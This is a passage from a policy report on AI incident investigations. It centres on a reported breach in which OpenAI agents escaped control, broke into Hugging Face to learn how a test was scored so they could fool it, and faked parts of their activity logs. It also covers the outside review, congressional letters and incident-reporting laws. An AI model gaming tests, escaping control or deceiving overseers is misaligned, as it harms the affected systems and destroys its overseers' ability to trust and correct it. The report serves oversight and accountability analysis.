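The reviewers' understanding depended heavily on what OpenAI gave them. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and wrote), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit the company supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt's later statement that the reviewers' picture of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on that last visit. If OpenAI had ended the review after the two days it first planned, the reviewers would have published a different account and might not have known that more transcripts would have changed it.

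They also could not use the model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. Locking up a dangerous model is reasonable, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the model from partway through the attack. Anthropic later learned a good deal by rerunning Mythos 5 from the middle of its own attack.

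The $400,000 in credits was more like research equipment than income, because three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The reviewers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but admitted that they might not have noticed.

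They interviewed a narrow group of people, too. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who could explain the data and the agents. The Columbia board and Quinn Emanuel had also interviewed the managers whose decisions were in question.

OpenAI's control of the text seems to have had a limited effect on the facts reported. METR stated at the top of the review that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to the review's conclusions. One noted removal concerned how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. They also edited the review for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

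The reviewers admitted in a footnote that they had known throughout the review that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that this awareness affected "judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope.

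Few reviewers disclose this kind of pressure, and the three had no obvious reason to do so except honesty. But a reader can't tell which sentences would have been more critical without it. Declining a fee doesn't remove the problem, because METR needs access from AI companies, and a company can withhold it next time without giving a reason. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need an invitation from Boeing to investigate an accident.

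### Whether it set a good precedent

METR wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". Jackson and Ford were less reassured. They gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and described the three as among the most respected researchers in their field. But they objected that a company with personal, institutional and financial interests at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", and would also decide what to do about the findings. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the logs (Casar, 2026).

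The case for the review is stronger than these criticisms suggest. OpenAI agreed to it eight days after disclosing its role, while its own investigation was still under way. It gave the reviewers transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence to the contrary. OpenAI also raised the reviewers' computing limits tenfold when they asked. After they complained about gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, whereas a company that wanted only a friendly report could have stopped after the first visit.

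The review also established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report emphasized that the agents were trying to find answers online. The reviewers concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's companion post includes much of this second explanation. Companies that want to prevent a similar attack need to know which explanation is right.

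The critics learned most of what they know about the review's limits from the reviewers themselves. A less scrupulous team could have accepted the same terms and said little about them.

So the review sets a good precedent for access to data, but its scope was too narrow. If the next company copies these terms, outsiders will again learn a lot about its models but nothing about its managers. Cotra, one of the three reviewers, seems to agree that the arrangement is not enough. According to Jackson and Ford, she wrote afterward that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

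### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress asked several of the questions that the two reports had left out. On August 3, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee made the first request, asking OpenAI for a briefing. They wanted to know, among other things, why the company had not identified the activity sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

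A week later, Casar and 28 other House members sent Altman 23 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Some were close to what a Columbia-style board would ask. The members asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident, and what OpenAI did about it. They also asked at what point the company could have halted the breach, what rules governed when staff must tell senior leaders, and whether staff followed those rules.

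OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. According to Casar, it mostly pointed to material that was already public, including its own report, a conference presentation and the METR and Redwood review. In a letter on September 2, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and listed what was missing, such as the number of times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and whether the company had told any government agency about the breach. He also pointed out that OpenAI had let its tests continue after the alerts of June 27 and July 5. Casar set a new deadline of September 15.

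The exchange shows that OpenAI could cite the narrow review as an answer to Congress, although the reviewers had agreed not to examine the matters Casar was asking about.

In a September 9 letter citing The New York Times, Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the outside review and supplying data on only a single week. The claim about the data is roughly right, though the agreed period was longer. Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had refused the reviewers anything, when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breach, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The last two questions matter because OpenAI had cited the committee's oversight as a reason to trust its investigation.

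The letter also raised a new allegation. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI's agents, and suggested that the company had known about the posts by June and cut off access. If they are right, people at OpenAI had another warning before July that the company did not include in its August report. Blumenthal asked for answers by September 24.

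The most significant request came from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. In a letter dated September 9, Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and provide records. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he wanted internal communications and the reasons for leaders' decisions. Records of this kind made the Columbia and Boeing findings possible, but they were outside the scope of the METR and Redwood review.

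According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, Hawley also accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and called it "reckless" to continue testing after signs of trouble. METR's statement about redactions partly addresses the first accusation, at least for the outside review.

The second is harder to judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, argued that it was not speculative, because the evidence came from OpenAI's own account. That account does show that people at the company had seen warning signs. But recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk, and OpenAI maintains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the messages. If that is true, "disorganized" would be a better word. The internal communications that Hawley requested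 could show whether those leaders knew.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Hawley's inquiry by saying that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The spokesperson was also responding to Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, who had asked OpenAI on September 10 to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

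All of these requests came in letters, not subpoenas. Casar and Blumenthal belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer on their own. Hawley, as a chairman, was in a stronger position to press for one. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the October 1 deadline, or whether Casar and Blumenthal received fuller replies.

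## How far independence explains the difference

If a company's control over a report fully explained why organizational causes are left out, those causes would appear only in independent investigations. The table compares 14 reports on six questions, and reports with the same six answers share a row.

| Report | Who appointed the investigators | Who paid | Who set the scope | What they could compel | Who controlled the text | Protection for testimony | Organizational causes named |
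|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers Commission, 1986 | President | NASA | President | Agencies' information, but no subpoenas | Commission | None | Flawed launch decision process, as a contributing cause |
| Columbia board, 2003 | NASA | Congress, through NASA | NASA's charter, revised under pressure | What NASA agreed to give | Board | Promise of confidentiality | Schedule, budgets, culture, weak safety staff |
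| NTSB on Tempe, 2019 | President and Senate | Congress | Statute | Documents and testimony | NTSB | Report barred from damages suits | Uber's safety culture and oversight |
| Indonesian committee on Lion Air, 2019 | Government | Government | Treaty annex | Little outside Indonesia | Committee | Treaty annex | None |
| House committee on the 737 MAX, 2020 | House majority | Congress | Committee | Documents and testimony | Majority staff | Whistleblower laws | Cost pressure, management failures, weak FAA oversight |
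| Prosecutors on Boeing, 2021 | Justice Department | Congress | Criminal law | Documents and testimony | Prosecutors and Boeing | Grand jury secrecy | None |
| Cyber Safety Review Board on Microsoft, 2024 | CISA's director | Government | Officials | Nothing | Board | Some sources anonymous | Low priority for security |
| Cruise's lawyers, 2024 | Cruise and GM | Cruise and GM | Cruise and GM | What the clients allowed | Lawyers, for their clients | Company's legal privilege | Poor leadership and coordination |
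| OpenAI on GPT-4o, 2025; Anthropic on Mythos 5, 2026 | Company | Company | Company | What managers allowed | Company | Company policy, if any | Testers who couldn't delay a release; a mistaken release decision |
| CrowdStrike, 2024; Microsoft, 2023; OpenAI on the breach, 2026 | Company | Company | Company | What managers allowed | Company | Company policy, if any | None |
| METR and Redwood on the breach, 2026 | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI gave computing credits | OpenAI, by agreement | What OpenAI supplied | Reviewers, subject to redaction | Not stated | None |

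Five of the seven official inquiries named organizational causes, and so did three of the seven reports that a company wrote or arranged. These cases aren't a random sample, so the fractions aren't evidence about reports in general. But if independence alone determined whether a report named organizational causes, the gap would be much wider.

Access to internal records matters more than subpoena power, which doesn't explain the pattern either. The board that investigated Microsoft had no subpoena power and still criticized the company's management, while prosecutors with a grand jury attributed Boeing's crime to two technical pilots. The best-supported findings came from people who had read NASA's slides, Boeing's minutes or Cruise's messages. The Indonesian investigators could not compel Boeing to produce records, and they could say that the company had misjudged pilots but not why.

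Records help only if investigators may use them to ask about management. METR and Redwood had 1,300 transcripts but had agreed not to assess OpenAI's response. Prosecutors also had a limited scope, because they were looking for a crime they could prove. When a report's scope is fixed in advance, that scope is probably the best guide to whether organizational causes appear. It is less useful for reports a company writes about itself, because the company can settle the scope after it knows what it wants to say.

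Independence matters because it determines who can limit what an investigation examines. It also seems to affect which organizational causes a report names. The Columbia board and the House committee each blamed a deadline or a budget, but none of the seven company-controlled reports names either as a cause. Cruise's lawyers harshly criticized its leaders, but the safety of the cars was outside the scope of their investigation.

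### Other explanations

Fatal accidents bring investigators more money and time, and the Columbia, Tempe and 737 MAX inquiries all followed deaths. But the inquiries into the Microsoft theft and the Cruise crash named organizational causes even though nobody died, and the Indonesian committee named none after 189 people died on the Lion Air flight.

Outside pressure fits the cases better than independence does, but it can either encourage or discourage candor. Cruise had little reason to keep its lawyers' review secret after a judge told the company to hand it over. Boeing faced lawsuits that made admissions expensive. OpenAI had received letters from Congress before it published its report on the breach, but it still limited the report to technical lessons. Pressure seems to produce candor mainly when an official can demand the document.

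The investigators' training probably matters too. Cruise's lawyers wrote a history of who knew what, while its engineers reconstructed the car's movements. METR's researchers, who study AI models, explained how the agents reasoned. The effect of training is hard to separate from that of the investigation's scope, because clients choose experts to suit the question they want answered.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. People remember the Columbia inquiry partly because it blamed the organization. Many NTSB cases end with a short report about something a pilot did. Comparing the Columbia report with an ordinary company postmortem sets one of the best official reports against routine work.

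Comparing two reports on the same failure reduces this problem, because the event and most of the publicity are the same for both. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed Microsoft's management for a failure that Microsoft had blamed on a crash dump. Boeing pointed to Lion Air's repairs and pilots, but the House committee also examined Boeing itself and found causes in its costs and managers. The outside reviewers of the OpenAI breach added no organizational causes, but they had agreed not to look for them. So when outsiders could ask about management, they went further than the company had. They also had more time, which may account for some of the difference.

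### The Washington collision

Investigators may also name organizational causes too readily. A recent NTSB case is a good test of this because the board listed an organizational cause first.

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. A year later, the NTSB adopted a statement of probable cause that begins with the FAA. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the FAA had placed a helicopter route too near a runway's approach path, failed to review the route regularly, and failed to act on recommendations for reducing the danger. The NTSB also cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft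 becomes responsible for avoiding it. The statement then lists the errors of the helicopter crew and the tower staff.

The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave senators the report's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Approaching planes were supposed to be four miles apart when they reached the runway, but the tower got less spacing than that about 40 percent of the time. Controllers made room by asking some pilots to switch to Runway 33. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at the route's 200-foot limit would pass only about 75 feet below a plane approaching that runway.

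The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work". Helicopter pilots had also adapted, and one Army instructor admitted he sometimes answered a traffic advisory before he had seen the other aircraft. The NTSB cited Vaughan and called this normalization of deviance.

### Hindsight

Once people know how something ended, they overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Volunteers read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57.2 percent.

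Fischhoff told another group that the Gurkhas had won, and these readers put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among readers who didn't know the result. Across all the stories in the experiment, learning an outcome raised its estimated probability by about 11 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still rated it too likely.

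Every accident investigator is in the position of those informed readers. The best protection is a warning written before the accident, and the Washington case has several. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing the part of the route where the 2025 collision happened. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots" was a term for hazards on the ground.

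Old warnings don't remove the bias completely, because investigators know which ones to look for. Between January 2011 and August 2023, people filed 520 reports about the airport through the controllers' safety reporting program, on all kinds of concerns. Even so, the FAA probably could have recognized at the time that the helicopter route deserved attention first, because pilots' reports, cockpit alarms and radar data all recorded close calls with helicopters. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA staff who reviewed them classified none of them as a near midair collision.

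The same caution applies to OpenAI's June 27 alert, whose importance at the time depended partly on how many similar alerts had proved harmless.

Investigators can also argue against their own conclusions. In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977), Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank but did not disappear when people had to explain how things could have turned out differently.

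### Where the search for causes stops

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that investigators rarely state their rule for stopping. In practice, they stop when they run out of information, reach something abnormal and familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or find something they know how to fix.

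This explains much about company postmortems without assuming bad faith. An engineer who discovers a missing test has found a familiar problem with an obvious remedy, so stopping there feels natural. Official investigators can also fail to get answers, even with legal authority to demand evidence. The NTSB repeatedly asked the FAA how it had decided in 2018 to downgrade the airport's tower, a change that affected controllers' pay, but never received the formula behind the decision. On many other occasions, the FAA failed to supply information or gave incomplete answers.

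The NTSB may also have stopped tracing causes before it reached Congress. In 2023 the regional control center asked for fewer arrivals per hour at Reagan National. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". The NTSB listed an "unsustainable" arrival rate as a contributing factor, but its statement doesn't mention Congress, which sets limits on flights at the airport and authorized five more daily round trips there in 2024. Vaughan had criticized the Rogers Commission for a similar omission. The NTSB is independent of the FAA but gets its budget from Congress. That gives it a reason to avoid criticizing Congress, though there is no evidence that it held back.

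The causes an investigation finds depend on its method as well as on where it stops. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel studied eight investigation manuals for *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen. They argued that investigators find causes that match those assumptions, then fix what they have found. In a 2010 follow-up study, they interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that many investigations stop at causes that already have a practical remedy.

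Technical and organizational investigations both have this problem. An investigator whose form has a box for "safety culture" will probably write something in it. The NTSB assessed the Army's safety culture under five headings from James Reason's work and found weaknesses under four. Under the fifth, it found that pilots felt free to raise concerns without fear of punishment. That favorable finding makes the method more believable than one that always finds fault, but one in five is not strong evidence.

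### The base-rate objection

Schedule pressure is also common in projects that succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that one project in 100 fails, and that 90 percent of failed projects and 85 percent of successful ones had tight deadlines. A project with a tight deadline then has about a 1.06 percent chance of failing, compared with 1 percent for all projects. An investigator who studies only the failures will find tight deadlines in 90 percent of them and may conclude that the deadlines are to blame.

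NASA flew 87 shuttle missions safely between Challenger and Columbia while it still had many of the habits that the Columbia board criticized. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and airplanes near the airport in Washington came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. None of these roughly 15,000 encounters ended in a collision.

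I think the right reply is to separate two questions.

The habits explain why there were so many chances for details such as a blocked radio call and an altimeter error to combine. They can't explain why two aircraft collided on that particular night, which depended on those details. Closing the route would have removed most of the chances at that spot.

A comparison with other airports would test this better, but the NTSB found that there was no standard measure of when aircraft are "too close." The FAA's post-accident study of helicopter routes left out Reagan National. The NTSB recommended a standard definition and a public database of close encounters, which would make the comparison possible.

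Without such data, the best evidence is a specific decision that someone made differently because of the pressure. Boeing's minutes from 2013 meet this standard because they show that employees planned to avoid more certification work and training by describing MCAS as a minor change. The Columbia board had weaker evidence that the schedule affected decisions about the foam.

The Washington case includes a decision of this kind, made on the night of the collision. The controller said he was asking arriving pilots to switch runways because the tower "wasn't getting spacing on final" and had planes waiting to depart. The pilots of Flight 5342 agreed, which took the plane across the helicopter route. For OpenAI, the equivalent would be a message that tests had to resume on July 7 because results were due on a certain date.

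The NTSB also rejected some plausible organizational causes. The tower was below its staffing target, but enough staff were present that night to give helicopters their own controller, so the board did not blame understaffing for the decision to combine the two jobs. It said it could not directly connect the 2018 downgrade to the accident, although controllers blamed the downgrade for low morale and the loss of experienced colleagues.

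The NTSB's finding about the FAA's safety culture is less careful. Some of the evidence is relevant, including the rejected proposals and former employees' fear of retaliation, but the tower's controllers told investigators they felt comfortable reporting safety concerns. The NTSB also cited the reassignment of the tower's managers after the collision, which can't have contributed to it. The Cyber Safety Review Board made the same mistake when it counted Microsoft's slow correction as evidence about the theft.

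### Whether naming a cause changes an organization

NASA reorganized after Challenger and Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, and when each had another accident, investigators found familiar weaknesses.

The Washington case shows in more detail what happens after the NTSB names a cause, because the FAA had already rejected one of the main remedies.

That remedy is ADS-B In, a receiver that picks up other aircraft's position broadcasts and warns the pilots. Most aircraft near busy airports must broadcast their position (ADS-B Out), but they don't have to carry the receiver. The NTSB had recommended receivers for some sightseeing flights after a 2019 collision in Alaska. In November 2024 the FAA replied that it would "not pursue additional ADS-B operator requirements at this time". The Washington collision happened about two months later, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier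 recommendations as a contributing factor.

The FAA acted quickly on the route itself, removing the dangerous section from its charts on March 14, 2025, three days after the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations. The wider reforms have been much slower. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026), none of which is binding.

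The Senate had already unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill requiring the receivers, in December 2025. Sam Graves, who chaired the House transportation committee, objected to the burden on private pilots. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that Homendy answered that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400. Fitting one to an airliner costs about $50,000. Homendy also told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried the equipment. In its written finding, the NTSB was more cautious, stating that better information "could have enabled" the crew to act earlier. A simulation suggested that the crew would have received their first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

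House leaders introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they said would address all 50 recommendations. The NTSB disagreed, and in a letter of February 26, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) told the sponsors that they could not support the bill, partly because it did not fully require the receivers. The NTSB also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its recommendations, according to its news release (NTSB, 2026). Within a month the sponsors had rewritten the bill, and the agency said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out. This is good evidence that specific, published findings can change what other people do, and it would have been much harder to hold a bill to a vague finding about culture.

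The House passed the revised bill in April, but the two chambers began their August recess without a compromise (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In September the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had still not agreed to require the receivers.

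Negotiators settled the civilian provisions in November and announced a full agreement on December 7. IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reports that the agreement would give most affected aircraft until December 31, 2031, to carry the equipment, and that some operators could seek two more years to install built-in systems. The agreement would also narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting its aircraft's positions. The FAA said that its leaders supported this kind of technology and that it would review the text, according to JC Post's *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026).

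The agreement also addresses the FAA's management. It would create an office to coordinate with the military and, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), set up an expert panel to evaluate the agency's new system for managing safety risks. As after Columbia, the equipment change has a firm deadline, while the organizational changes will take longer and their success will be harder to judge. Lawmakers expected to attach the agreement to a year-end spending bill, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), but Congress had not passed it as of December 8.

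## What current AI incident laws require

The NTSB could trace the Washington collision to the FAA because federal law makes the NTSB responsible for investigating such accidents and lets it demand evidence. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU) require companies to notify the government of some incidents. As of December 2026, none of these laws creates a comparable investigator or requires anyone outside the company to find out why its managers let an incident happen. Fischer and Presta observed in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that, in practice, companies decide how, when and what to report.

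New York's law closely follows California's, so the table leaves it out.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Federal demand and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Act binding, code voluntary | Guidance voluntary, force of the demand unclear |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | AI developers |
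| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | "Immediately", according to the White House |
| Who investigates | Nobody in particular | The company, and the European Commission if it chooses | The company |
| What the public must receive | A yearly anonymized summary, starting in 2027 | Nothing | Nothing |

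### SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), took effect in 2026. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds, and the next table applies them to the breach.

| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
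| Someone gets into, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), causing death or injury | No, because there were no known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, because there was no known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but there were no known injuries |
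| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told legislators on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. For the first three kinds, this follows from the definitions.

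The fourth is harder to dismiss, because some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their honesty. Before deciding whether to report, the developer must then judge whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The research group LawAI argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that no developer can make this judgment with confidence. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the law's text does not clearly require it.

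It is also unclear whether the law covered the main model. SB 53 applies to incidents involving models above the computing threshold, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether its internal model exceeded it.

The emergency office defended the law, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, doubted whether any company was complying. Outsiders can't easily tell, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

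State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a California report can leave out

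Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI could have complied with a very short report. The law requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not require a cause, so OpenAI could have described the agents' escape without mentioning the June 27 alert or the decision to resume testing on July 7. Updates are optional, and as LawAI points out, nothing in SB 53 lets the emergency office order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

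*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to manage their risks and disclose evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. But verification is weak for incidents. The emergency office has to review each incident report, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the logs or emails behind one.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. This could deter a company from publishing a false explanation. But the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that gives no explanation does not violate this prohibition.

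A lawsuit could still bring out facts about a company's management. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they respond to critical safety incidents and which "internal governance practices" make sure staff follow the framework. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a lawsuit could examine who ignored an escalation rule and why. But companies write these rules themselves and can make them vague enough that they are hard to break.

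Employees might also report problems. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer on call for routine alerts might not know whether they are covered. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

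California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the breach. This may be the state's best chance of obtaining OpenAI's internal records, because his department has general investigative powers that do not depend on SB 53. But Bonta will presumably be looking for violations of the law. The Justice Department's case against Boeing had a similar focus, and the resulting official account largely left out the pressure to avoid pilot training.

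### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2027. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. If the effective date has not changed, the law did not apply to the breach.

Companies will report incidents to New York's Department of Financial Services, according to KPMG's comparison of state laws. They will have less time to report than in California. The bill that the legislature first passed allowed 72 hours, according to the technology trade group CCIA, and IAPP lists the shorter deadline among the differences from California's law that remained after the bill was amended.

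A faster report is useful in an emergency, but it may contain even less about causes because the company will have had only a few days to look for them. KPMG describes New York's critical safety incidents in much the same terms as California's, so a similar breach would probably fall below New York's reporting threshold too. A company that did have to report could probably leave out its managers' decisions. New York's law also lacks SB 53's specific protections for whistleblowers.

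Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reviewed the state and EU rules and concluded that they do not reliably lead to independent investigations.

### Why OpenAI notified the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. On a literal reading, the breach probably fell outside the EU's AI Act as well, so the fact that OpenAI reported it does not mean the Act has a lower threshold than SB 53.

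Article 55 requires companies to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", in the words quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the definition reproduced by DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
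- a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI considered harm to property the only plausible fit, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems but did not physically damage anything. The definition fits poorly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with particular uses and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

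Two nonbinding documents fill this gap. The Commission's guidelines classify serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a report when a model's involvement leads to such a breach. OpenAI had signed the code. The contrast with California therefore depends less on the two statutes than on the Commission's interpretation and OpenAI's voluntary commitment.

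There was also some doubt about whether the Act covered the models, because it generally applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model behind most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining agents, went on sale on July 9, two days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part in it. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting.

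The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, after the breach. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting under those conditions. But it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. These cases could reflect honest doubt about the law, but they also show that reporting still depends heavily on how a company interprets it.

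### Root causes and the Commission's powers

The Code of Practice requires much more than SB 53 does. Its signatories must describe the chain of events, include a root cause analysis, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

But the required analysis is mostly technical. It covers the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. OpenAI could meet this requirement by explaining how impossible tasks and earlier training had encouraged its agents to cheat. It would not clearly have to explain why staff resumed testing, who approved the decision, or whether a deadline influenced it.

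Another part of the code comes closer to addressing organizational causes. Signatories promise to assign clear responsibility for managing serious risks, give the responsible staff enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Commission has indicated that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, so it could ask whether the people who saw OpenAI's early warnings had the authority to stop a test.

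To pursue such questions, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a company under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. Latham & Watkins notes that the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. METR and Redwood had none of these powers when they reviewed the breach.

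Of the regimes discussed here, the EU therefore has the strongest legal basis for an independent finding about a company's organization. But the Commission doesn't have to investigate any particular incident. Its powers are meant for checking compliance and assessing the risks of models, and neither article provides for sworn testimony from employees. It also doesn't have to publish what it learns, so the public might never read a harsh conclusion about a company's management.

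### The federal demand and guidance

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told AI developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

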